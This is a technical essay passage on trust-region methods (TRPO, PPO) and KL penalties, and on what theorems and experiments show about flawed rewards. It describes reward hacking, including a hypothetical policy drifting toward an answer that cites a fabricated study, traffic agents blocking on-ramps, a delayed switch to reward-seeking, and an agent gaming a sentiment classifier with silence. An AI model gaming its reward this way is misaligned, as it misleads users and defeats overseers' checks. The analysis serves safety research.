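The distance is squared for the same reason that the error in the soup example was $5p^2$. The surrogate correctly values the first decision where the new policy differs from the old one. It is wrong only when the policies differ again in a state that the first difference changed, and the probability of two differences is on the order of $\alpha^2$.

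Schulman and colleagues then replaced $\alpha^2$ with the KL divergence, which is never smaller. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on the same theorem to train language models, uses a tighter relation, that $\alpha^2$ is at most half the divergence. With it the bound becomes

$$\eta(\pi')\;\ge\;L_\pi(\pi')-C\max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi'),\qquad C=\frac{2\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

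If each update picks the policy that maximizes the right-hand side, the return can't fall, even though the surrogate is inaccurate. The old policy is one of the candidates, and its right-hand side equals exactly $\eta(\pi)$, because its divergence from itself is zero and its surrogate value is its own return. The new policy's right-hand side must be at least as large, and its return is at least that value.

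The penalty coefficient $C$ needed for this grows with the square of the effective horizon $H=1/(1-\gamma)$. $C$ is 180 times the largest advantage for a horizon of 10 steps, 19,800 times for 100 steps and about 2 million times for 1,000. A longer horizon gives the new policy more chances to depart from the old one, and each departure can reduce the reward at more of the later steps.

Suppose an agent never deletes its owner's database before an update, but does so with probability 0.005 at each decision afterwards. The divergence in the direction used in the bound is only 0.005 nats, but the chance of at least one deletion over a run of 200 decisions is 63%.

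### Natural gradient, TRPO and PPO

Nobody trains large networks by maximizing this bound. Doing so requires finding the largest divergence over all possible states, and Schulman and colleagues note that the prescribed penalty would make the steps very small. Practical methods replace parts of the procedure with alternatives that need less computation, and each method loses part of the guarantee.

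The natural gradient, which Kakade had already applied to policies, replaces the surrogate with its slope and the KL divergence with a quadratic approximation. The update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{old}}+\frac{1}{\lambda}F^{-1}\nabla L,$$

where $\theta$ are the network's parameters and the Fisher matrix $F$ records how fast the divergence grows as the parameters move in each direction. This matters because equal changes in parameters can have very unequal effects. Let a single parameter $\theta$ give an action the probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Raising $\theta$ from 0 to 1 moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, a divergence of 0.12 nats. Raising it from 5 to 6 moves the probability from 0.993 to 0.998, a divergence of 0.0025 nats, some 49 times smaller. An ordinary gradient method would treat these as steps of the same length.

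The natural gradient guarantees improvement only for steps that are small enough, and it does not specify how small. With a fixed $\lambda$, the update does not measure how far the policy has moved.

TRPO adds that check. At each update it maximizes the surrogate subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi')\big]\le\delta.$$

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) first finds the natural-gradient direction. For a network with a million parameters, the Fisher matrix would have a trillion entries, so the algorithm solves for the direction without constructing the matrix. It then takes the longest step allowed by a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence, and shortens it until the surrogate objective improves and the actual divergence is within the limit. Schulman and colleagues report that without this check, the algorithm occasionally took steps so large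 that performance collapsed.

TRPO loses the guarantee of improvement, however, because $\delta$ is chosen by experiment and has no connection to $C$. TRPO also limits the average divergence across states, whereas the theorem uses the maximum. A state that accounts for one visit in a thousand adds only 0.01 nats to the average, even if the policy changes there by 10 nats. Finally, the theorem assumes exact advantages, but TRPO has only estimates.

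Later theorems gave a weaker guarantee. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derived a bound that uses the average divergence, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) used such a bound to show that a TRPO step can reduce the return by at most an amount that depends on $\delta$. This limit is useful, but it still allows the return to fall at every update.

PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, needs no Fisher matrix at all. For each sampled action it computes the ratio $r$ of the action's new probability to its old one, and maximizes the average of

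$$\min\big(r\hat{A},\;\mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big),$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the estimated advantage and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. A typical $\epsilon$ is 0.2.

Suppose an action had probability 0.5 and an estimated advantage of 1. Raising its probability to 0.6 raises the term from 1 to 1.2, but raising it further gains nothing because the term stays at 1.2. Similarly, if the advantage is −1, lowering the probability below 0.4 gains nothing. The minimum matters when the policy has moved in the wrong direction. If the probability of the bad action has risen to 0.75, the ratio is 1.5, and the term takes the unclipped value of −1.5 instead of the clipped −1.2, so lowering the probability still increases the term.

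Clipping makes it possible to run ordinary gradient ascent several times over the same data. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly describes it as an approximation to a trust region without the overhead of second-order methods such as TRPO. But clipping doesn't guarantee that an action's probability stays within the range. Updates for other actions can still push it out, because all actions share the same network. Once the probability is outside the range in the direction favored by the unclipped objective, the action's own gradient is zero, so it neither pushes the probability further nor pulls it back.

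The PPO paper's argument establishes only that the clipped objective is a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate, although the introduction calls the objective a lower bound on the policy's performance. The surrogate can be far above the real return, as it was in the soup example. PPO also does not cap the divergence, so it lacks the limit on losses that holds for an exact TRPO step.

### How far the guarantees reach

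Schulman and colleagues used $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$ in all their robot experiments. At a divergence of 0.01 nats, the penalty in the bound is 198 times the largest advantage. A change of that size can raise the surrogate by at most about 14 times the largest advantage, so the bound guarantees no improvement. To guarantee any, the divergence would have to stay below about 0.00005 nats, roughly 200 times smaller than their limit. (With their own looser inequality, the gap is larger still.) The support for steps of this size comes from their tests, in which TRPO tended to improve steadily. This is possible because the bound covers the worst case.

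Raising the surrogate guarantees improvement in the true return if the gain exceeds the full penalty, which is a much stronger condition than staying within a customary trust region. Papers sometimes blur the two, as when *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) says that the guarantee holds as long as the deviation is controlled. With neural networks, errors in the estimated values can also corrupt an update, even with unlimited data. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), Kakade and Langford's algorithm still had no version for approximated value functions that kept its guarantee at every step.

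*Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies* (Sun, 2023) showed that the guarantee can hold without keeping successive policies close. It generalizes the surrogate and limits the largest advantage-weighted ratio between the policies' probabilities. The theorems require some way to bound the surrogate's error, and a trust region is one such way.

The return in all these theorems is calculated from the reward that the designers supplied. Schulman and colleagues call this return the "true objective" to distinguish it from the surrogate. If the supplied reward is a proxy, an algorithm that satisfied the bound exactly would be guaranteed never to reduce the proxy reward, but it would have no guarantee about the true reward. Overoptimization could make the results worse even while the proxy improved at every update.

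Small steps don't keep a policy near its starting point either. In the two-answer example, seven updates of 0.01 nats moved a probability from 0.5 to above 0.9. Schulman and colleagues ran 200 updates on their robot tasks and 500 on Atari games, with the same limit on each update.

Kakade and Langford proved that many tiny steps can bring a policy close to the best one for the given reward, provided training visits the states that the best policy would visit. With $\gamma=0.99$, their theorem allows up to 288 million updates to come within a tenth of the largest reward, even with ideal coverage of the states. If training rarely visits the important states, the policy can stop far from the best one. Neither outcome depends on staying close to the original behaviour.

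The guarantee doesn't carry over to a KL penalty toward a fixed reference policy, although such a penalty does keep training near a chosen point. *Learning to Constrain Policy Optimization with Virtual Trust Region* (2022) states that constraining an update toward a policy other than the sampling policy breaks steady improvement, though the paper constructs a pair of trust regions that preserves it. The proof of the bound depended on the penalty being zero when the policy doesn't change. With a penalty toward a reference, a policy that has already drifted is penalized even if it stays where it is, so an update may lower return in order to move the policy back.

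## Theorems on flawed rewards

Engineers use a KL penalty toward a fixed reference policy to guard against errors they expect in the reward, not for steady improvement, which it doesn't guarantee. They hope that a policy that stays close to a model with acceptable behaviour will avoid the answers that the reward overrates. Whether this works depends on how the reward is wrong and how good the reference policy is.

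### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the policy that maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence has a simple formula. It multiplies the reference probability of each response $y$ by an exponential factor and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

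To see that nothing does better, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\ln Z$, and put this into the objective. For any policy $\pi$ the reference probabilities cancel and leave

$$\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

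Suppose a model can give three answers to a medical question. A plain answer has a reference probability of 0.90, a detailed one 0.099, and one that cites a fabricated study 0.001. Their true rewards are 1, 2 and −5. The reward model scores the two honest answers correctly, but the citation impresses it and it gives the fabricated answer a 5. The formula yields these policies:

| | Reference | $\beta=2.5$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ |
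|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0.900 | 0.855 | 0.735 | 0.195 |
| Detailed answer | 0.099 | 0.140 | 0.220 | 0.159 |
| Fabricated answer | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.646 |
| Divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 3.96 |
| Expected proxy reward | 1.103 | 1.159 | 1.398 | 3.744 |
| Expected true reward | 1.093 | 1.112 | 0.952 | −2.719 |

A little optimization raises the true reward, because the detailed answer becomes more likely while the fabricated one is still rare. Further optimization erases this gain, since the probability of the fabricated answer approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0, and the true reward falls toward −5.

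In general, as $1/\beta$ grows, the expected true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the true and proxy rewards under the current policy, so the turning point is where this covariance changes sign. The covariance is 0.065 under the reference policy, so the true reward rises at first. At $\beta=1$ it is −0.83, because the fabricated answer is now common enough to dominate the covariance.

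The best penalized policy earns about 6.1 more than the unpenalized one, but only 0.02 more than the reference policy, which needed no training. Finding the best $\beta$, about 2.3 here, requires knowing the true rewards.

### Light and heavy tails

The example contains one badly overrated answer, but a reward model makes errors of many sizes. A KL penalty's ability to contain the large errors depends on how quickly they become rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and studies how both are distributed over the reference policy's responses. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ax}$ with $a > 0$, so extreme values are rare but not astronomically rare. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, unlike the normal distribution, which has light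 tails.

If the error has light tails and is independent of the true reward, loosening the penalty keeps improving the policy. The exponential in the formula for $\pi^*$ splits into a product of two factors, one depending only on the true reward and the other only on the error. Because the two are independent, the true reward's distribution shifts exactly as it would if there were no error. For example, suppose the true reward and the error are normal with mean zero and standard deviations 1 and 2. At $\beta=1$, the proxy reward rises by 5 and the true reward by 1, at a divergence of 2.5 nats. At $\beta=0.5$, they rise by 10 and 2, at 10 nats. Four-fifths of the proxy's gain is error, but the true reward can keep rising without limit as long as it is unbounded.

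When the proxy reward has heavy tails, however, its average can rise by any amount with arbitrarily little KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy's responses score above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ when $t$ is large, so the probability of a score above 1,000 is one in a billion. If a new policy raises the total probability of such responses to 1% and scales everything else down slightly, the average proxy reward rises by at least 10, since 1% of 1,000 is 10, and the divergence is only 0.15 nats. With a threshold of 100,000, a probability of one in 10,000 also gives a gain of at least 10, and the divergence drops to 0.0024 nats. Higher thresholds can bring the divergence as close to zero as desired, for this or any other gain.

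This works because raising a probability from $q$ to $p$ adds a KL divergence of roughly $p\ln(p/q)$. Moving the threshold out by a factor of 100 divides $p$ by 100, while the logarithm only grows from 16 to 25. If the probability of exceeding $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, the logarithm would grow in proportion to the threshold, and the gain of 10 would require about 10 nats at either threshold. In the heavy-tailed case the sum $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so there is no best policy, however strong the penalty.

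Kwa and colleagues proved that if the true reward has light tails, its average cannot rise noticeably while the divergence is close to zero. The optimized policy answers like the reference model 9,999 times out of 10,000 and otherwise gives an answer that the reward model scores far too highly. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization brings no benefit over the reference policy, a milder outcome than the −5 in the medical example.

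The construction also applies to language models whose reward depends only on the finished text. A related result, which does not involve KL divergence, covers keeping only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error's tail is heavy enough, the average true reward of the remaining responses approaches the average over all responses as the threshold rises.

These theorems prove that such policies exist, not that training would find them. An optimizer learns from responses it has sampled, and it won't find one with a probability of $10^{-15}$ unless something leads it there gradually. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that in penalized training the reward and the divergence would both grow. They are more worried about a hard cap on the divergence. Under a cap, a policy that already cheats occasionally can raise its score by cheating in more extreme ways, and it can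 stay within the cap by letting the quality of its ordinary answers fall back toward its earlier level.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two real reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed scores. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and the larger model's scores on the Llama texts looked approximately normal. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Because sampling gives little information about extreme scores, they also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score as highly as possible. The best sequence they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.026.

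This evidence suggests that the tails were light, though no search can cover the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and later reward models may differ. The theorem rules out a fall in true reward when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already observed such a fall in experiments with learned reward models, so Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors are probably not independent.

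The medical example shows that light tails guarantee little without independence. Its rewards never exceed 5, so they have no tail, yet the policy still ends at −5 because the only error is in the reward for the worst answer. For the same reason, a checker that awards only 0 or 1 prevents unlimited proxy reward but not cheating.

It is also not enough for the errors to average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true reward is normal with standard deviation 1. Responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 receive an error with standard deviation 2, and all others are scored without error. The probability that a response has a true reward above 10 is around $10^{-23}$, while the probability that it is mediocre but scores above 10 because of error is more than $10^{-8}$, so selecting for very high scores selects mediocre responses.

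### A bound from correlation

Independence is a strong assumption to make about a reward model. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes only that the proxy and true rewards are positively correlated under the reference policy. This matches how people choose proxies. In one of the paper's examples, a program controls a few self-driving cars in traffic, and the designer rewards high average speed because it goes with short journey times in ordinary traffic. The optimized program learns to block the motorway's on-ramps with its cars, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

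They define reward hacking as a policy optimized for such a correlated proxy earning less true reward than the reference policy. In the medical example, where the correlation is 0.57, the policy at $\beta=1$ meets this definition and the policy at $\beta=2.5$ does not.

Their main theorem uses two further quantities. A policy's occupancy measure $\mu$ is the share of its time, with later steps discounted, that it spends taking each action in each state. The chi-squared divergence is

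$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum\frac{(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})^2}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}},$$

with the sum running over all pairs of state and action. Let $\kappa$ be the correlation, and let $\Delta$ and $\tilde\Delta$ be the gains in true and proxy reward over the reference policy, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference. Then

$$\Delta\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\kappa}\Big(\tilde\Delta-\sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})}\Big).$$

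The proof splits the proxy reward into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder, which has variance $1-\kappa^2$ under the reference policy. The average of any quantity can change between two distributions by at most its standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. This caps how much the remainder can contribute to the proxy's gain, so any gain above the cap must come from the true reward.

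For the medical answers, occupancy is the probability of each answer. At $\beta=2.5$ the theorem guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 0.015, and the actual gain is 0.019. At $\beta=1$ it allows a loss of up to 0.169, and the actual loss is 0.141.

A designer can also train on the bound directly, maximizing the proxy reward minus a multiple of the square root of the chi-squared divergence. In the example, the best policy under that objective gives the detailed answer with probability 0.954, the fabricated one with probability 0.046, and never the plain one. Its true reward is 1.68, whereas no KL penalty achieves more than 1.11. This policy is 2.34 nats from the reference, about twelve times as far as the policy at $\beta=1$ that did worse than no training.

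The two penalties differ in how they treat an answer that becomes much more likely than before. The KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probability, while the chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio itself. A KL penalty therefore lets probabilities grow exponentially with reward, while a chi-squared penalty lets them grow only in proportion to reward above some cut-off. In the heavy-tailed construction, as the threshold moved from 1,000 to 100,000, the KL divergence fell from 0.15 to 0.0024 nats, while the chi-squared divergence rose from about 100,000 to 10 million.

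A practical weakness of the bound is that setting the penalty requires knowing the correlation, which means measuring true reward on a sample of the reference policy's behavior. A sample of 500 medical answers would have a 61% chance of containing no fabricated ones. In that case, the two rewards would appear to agree perfectly, and the formula would give a penalty of zero.

Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that the bound is useless in some problems, because no policy makes the right-hand side positive even though a better policy exists. The theorem gives no guarantee of improvement for behavior that the reference policy never shows, since such behavior makes the divergence infinite.

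### Five tests with a known true reward

Penalties in RLHF compare action probabilities, not occupancy measures. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer, but over many steps, policies with similar action probabilities can have very different occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues show this with a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward overweights the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step takes similar actions, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee a gain in true reward.

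Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies in five settings: traffic, the insulin pump, lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes, and RLHF with a large reward model standing in for the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. Occupancy has no direct formula in such settings, so they trained a second network to tell the two policies' behavior apart and estimated the divergence from its output. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, with traffic and insulin figures in thousands. Where they tried two versions of an occupancy penalty, the table shows the better result.

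| | Reference | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.07 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as actions | 16.94 | none |

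Policies trained without a penalty did worse than the reference policy every time, usually by a wide margin. The ordinary KL penalty on actions prevented this collapse in all five settings, but it produced practically no gains in the pandemic and insulin tasks. Penalties on occupancy produced real gains in both. The advantage of chi-squared over KL is less clear. It is large in the tomato task, but KL did better in the pandemic task, and in RLHF the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between seeds under the KL penalty.

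Comparison with the last column shows how much a good reward would have been worth. In the traffic and insulin tasks, the best constrained policy closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and one trained on the true reward. In the pandemic it closed about a fifth. (For the tomatoes it even came out ahead, so training on the true reward evidently didn't find the best policy.)

Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of penalty strengths for each method and reported the one with the highest true reward, which a designer who lacks the true reward couldn't do. They found that chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, which matters more in practice than a small lead at the best setting. The proxy was already known to fail on these tasks, so the results don't show how often a penalty would help with an arbitrary reward.

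### When the reference policy is a prediction

The discussion so far has assumed that the reference policy is harmless. In practice, it is a language model trained to predict what people write, and it is the people's behavior that designers trust. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that keeping a policy close to a prediction of trustworthy people is a much weaker safeguard than keeping it close to how those people actually behave.

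Suppose, for example, that people never take a certain harmful action, but a good imitator trained on finite data gives it a probability of 0.005. The people's divergence from the imitator is only 0.005 nats, so the imitation is excellent. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because the policy sometimes does what they never do. Training the imitator makes the people's divergence from it small, but doesn't bound the policy's divergence from the people.

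An agent that seeks reward can exploit the gap. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives each a starting weight that halves with each extra bit of program length. One program that explains human behavior is "act as people do", and another is "act as people do until a certain event happens, then do whatever maximizes the reward". If the event has never happened, both programs fit the data equally well, and the imitator can give the first more weight only because it is shorter.

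If the extra instructions take 100 bits, the imitator therefore gives the program with the switch at least $2^{-100}$ times the probability it gives the plain program. An agent that waits for the event and then switches diverges from the imitator by at most about $100\ln 2\approx 69$ nats in total, however long it acts afterwards. A cap on the lifetime divergence would have to be below that level to exclude the plan, no matter how decent the people in the training data were.

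More data barely helps, because it rules out only switches triggered by events that have already occurred, and there is always a simple event that has not. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

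Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, as both the reference policy and the environment. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's, and the reward was a small sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. They first tried the usual KL penalty per token, but could not tune it. Either the agent found a high-reward strategy and the penalty became negligible, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. They then built a policy network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole 256-token conversation.

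The agent learned to say nothing, because the student tended to be silent when the teacher was, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used most of its allowed KL divergence on the first few empty lines. Once the transcript showed mutual silence, Mixtral predicted more of it, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. When allowed 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies and so more reward.

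When another language model compared transcripts, it chose the untrained Mixtral's over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. Longer conversations with the same total KL budget had a lower average divergence per token, but the share of empty lines stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. Anyone judging safety by nats per token would have missed this.

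The experiment had only six usable runs and used a reward that nobody would choose for a real teacher. It supports the part of the argument that says a modest KL divergence can be enough for a lasting switch to simple behavior unlike a person's. It doesn't test the claim that plans for gaining nearly maximal reward are generally simple. The ideal imitator in the theorem also can't be computed. Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to show the full failure.

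They don't conclude that KL divergence is the wrong measure. A limit on total variation distance, for example, would be worse. Even with a perfect reference policy, a limit of 0.01 would let a policy give 1% of its probability to an action the reference never takes, whereas any finite limit on KL divergence would rule that action out.

Their remedy is to use a pessimistic imitator as the reference policy. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns it. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The probabilities then sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. These requests become rare over time. As long as the set contains a correct model, which holds with high probability if the set is large enough, a system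 that stays within a given KL divergence of the imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the people.

Nobody knows how to build such an imitator efficiently, and the researchers who proposed it expect it to make systems less capable, which is the opposite of a negative alignment tax. They write that any penalty that rules out radically inhuman behavior could also limit what a superhuman system can achieve.

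### Whether a penalty repairs the reward

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call the KL penalty a last-resort hedge. They argue that it limits the damage from a flawed reward by limiting how far the policy can move, but the policy still maximizes the same flawed reward within that small region.

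The formula for the best policy supports these results in one respect. In the medical example, every value of $\beta$ raises the odds of the fabricated answer over the detailed one, compared with the reference policy. At $\beta=2.5$ the odds rise by a factor of 3.3. If there are only two answers and the reward ranks them wrongly, any amount of training makes the policy worse, so the best penalty is one strong enough to prevent any change.

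But the objection is slightly overstated, because the penalty does add information. We can rewrite the penalized objective as the expected value of $r(y)+\beta\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ plus a bonus for randomness. This marks down every answer according to how rarely the reference model gives it. At $\beta=1$ the adjusted scores of the plain, detailed and fabricated answers are 0.89, −0.31 and −1.91, so the fabricated answer drops from the top of the ranking to the bottom. The adjustment corrects the reward when the overrated answers are rare. It does not correct an overrated habit that the reference model already has, such as flattery in half its answers, and it wrongly penalizes the detailed answer for being unusual.

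Wang and colleagues want to correct the reward signal instead. They consider all reward functions within a certain distance of the learned one and look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the shortfall from the best policy under the same reward function. In practice this adds a bonus to the reward of certain sampled responses. They still use the KL divergence, but as a gauge. The further the policy has drifted from the reference, the larger the errors they allow for. They justify this with a bound on the average size of the error under the new policy,

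$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\text{error}|\;\le\;\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,e^{\lambda|\text{error}|}\Big),$$

which holds for any positive $\lambda$. With heavy-tailed errors the last term is infinite and the bound is empty, in agreement with Kwa and colleagues.

They tested the method on a language model with 500 million parameters, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one to measure true reward. Averaged over five seeds, true reward under their method peaked at 1.43 above the starting model. PPO peaked at 1.20, and GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each answer against others to the same prompt, at 1.27. A method that discourages answers outside the range covered by existing data reached 0.96. However, the comparison included no run with a KL penalty toward the reference policy, so it doesn't show whether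 correcting the reward works better than the penalty they criticize.

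## Ablations on simulated tasks and fixed datasets

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a method, keep the rest the same and compare the results. Theorems about trust regions guarantee improvement only for steps far smaller than the ones engineers take, so support for the looser limits used in practice comes from ablations. Researchers have run many of them on simulated robots and video games.

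Simulated tasks suit the question because the reward is the intended one. In one of the tasks that Schulman and colleagues used to test TRPO, a hopping robot earned reward for forward speed and for every step on which it stayed upright, minus a small charge for effort. The score they reported was the total of that same reward. A constraint can't raise such a score by correcting a flawed objective, or by choosing among solutions that the objective scores equally. Any gain must come from better estimates or a better search. (The match is slightly imperfect, because these algorithms usually discount later rewards and the score may not.)

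### Trust regions on robots and Atari games

Schulman and colleagues compared TRPO, which limits the KL divergence, with the natural gradient, which uses a fixed penalty coefficient instead. They tried a range of step sizes for the natural gradient and kept the best. Over five runs each, both methods learned to balance a pole on a cart and to swim, but only TRPO learned to hop and walk forward. The results favor a limit over a fixed penalty. They don't show what happens without any restriction, because both methods restrict the update.

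"Trust Region Policy Optimization" also reports one run of TRPO on each of seven Atari games. The standard version beat an early form of deep Q-learning on four of them, but on Breakout it scored 11 and deep Q-learning scored 168. A method that combined tree search with supervised training beat TRPO on all seven. These algorithms differ in much more than the trust region, and scores vary a lot from run to run, so the results show little about its effect.

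For the ablation in the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues trained the same kind of network on seven simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds for each, and changed only how the algorithm limited its updates. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1. The KL penalties in this test apply to divergence from the sampling policy, not from a fixed reference.

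| Limit on the update | Settings | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.39 |
| Clipping | $\epsilon$ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| KL penalty, coefficient adjusted to reach a target | target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| KL penalty, fixed coefficient | $\beta$ = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |

Every version with a limit did far better than the version without one. The ranking of the limits is less certain, since clipping at 0.3 did worse than several KL penalties.

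The score of −0.39 overstates how badly the unrestricted version did in general. It is negative because of a single task, HalfCheetah, in which a two-legged robot runs. If the other six scores lay between 0 and 1, the HalfCheetah score must have been between −2.7 and −8.7. From the average alone, the results on the other six tasks could have been anything from useless to nearly perfect.

Schulman and colleagues also compared complete algorithms on 49 Atari games. PPO had the highest average reward over all of training on 30 games. ACER, a more complicated algorithm, had the highest on 18, and A2C, a simpler method without a trust region, on one. Over the last hundred episodes, ACER did best on 28 games and PPO on 19. PPO's advantage over ACER was therefore faster learning.

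### How much of the gain comes from the code

PPO's standard code contains nine details that the original paper leaves out or barely mentions, such as rescaling rewards and normalizing the robot's sensor readings. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues separated the effect of these details from that of the trust region by removing the details from PPO, adding them to TRPO, and running a version of PPO without clipping. They averaged each score over at least 80 trained agents.

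| | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with code details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without code details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with code details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without code details | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with code details but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The details raised PPO's scores by 17 to 20% and TRPO's by 9 to 76%. Clipping made a clear difference only on the walker, where it added 15%. On the other two robots, the uncertainty ranges overlap. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that PPO doesn't need clipping to perform well.

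The unclipped version of PPO that Engstrom and colleagues tested had other restrictions on how far an update could go, so its results don't show that PPO can do without small steps. The best settings they found for it used learning rates between 5 and 7.5 times lower than those of ordinary PPO, and a cap on the size of each gradient, which their ordinary PPO runs left switched off. In ordinary PPO, the probability ratios regularly left the permitted range, as the clipping rule allows, but the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed below the limit that TRPO used.

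The PPO paper tuned the strength of each constraint but kept the learning rate the same, so the unrestricted version, which scored −0.39, had no setting to tune. A lower learning rate might have raised its score. Engstrom and colleagues' results don't settle this, because they didn't test HalfCheetah, the task on which the unrestricted version failed so badly.

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, compared PPO with unrestricted methods more fairly. They trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots and varied over 50 design choices. For each group of choices, they drew the settings at random, including the learning rate, and judged each option by roughly the best result expected from 20 attempts. PPO did best on four robots and was among the best on HalfCheetah. The two methods without a trust region did worse than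 PPO on all five. One of them, V-trace, follows nearly the same gradient as PPO would with its clipping removed.

They call trust regions crucial for learning from few samples, and attribute the difference to data reuse. PPO goes over each batch of data several times, so by the last pass the data come from an older version of the policy. This reuse was also crucial for learning quickly, but it works only if the policy doesn't change too much while the batch is in use.

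The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Andrychowicz and colleagues averaged each agent's performance over the whole of training, so a slow learner scored poorly even if it ended well. Engstrom and colleagues focused on the final reward. An unclipped method with a low learning rate could score worse than a clipped one on the first measure and match it on the second. If so, the trust region mainly reduces the number of samples needed for training.

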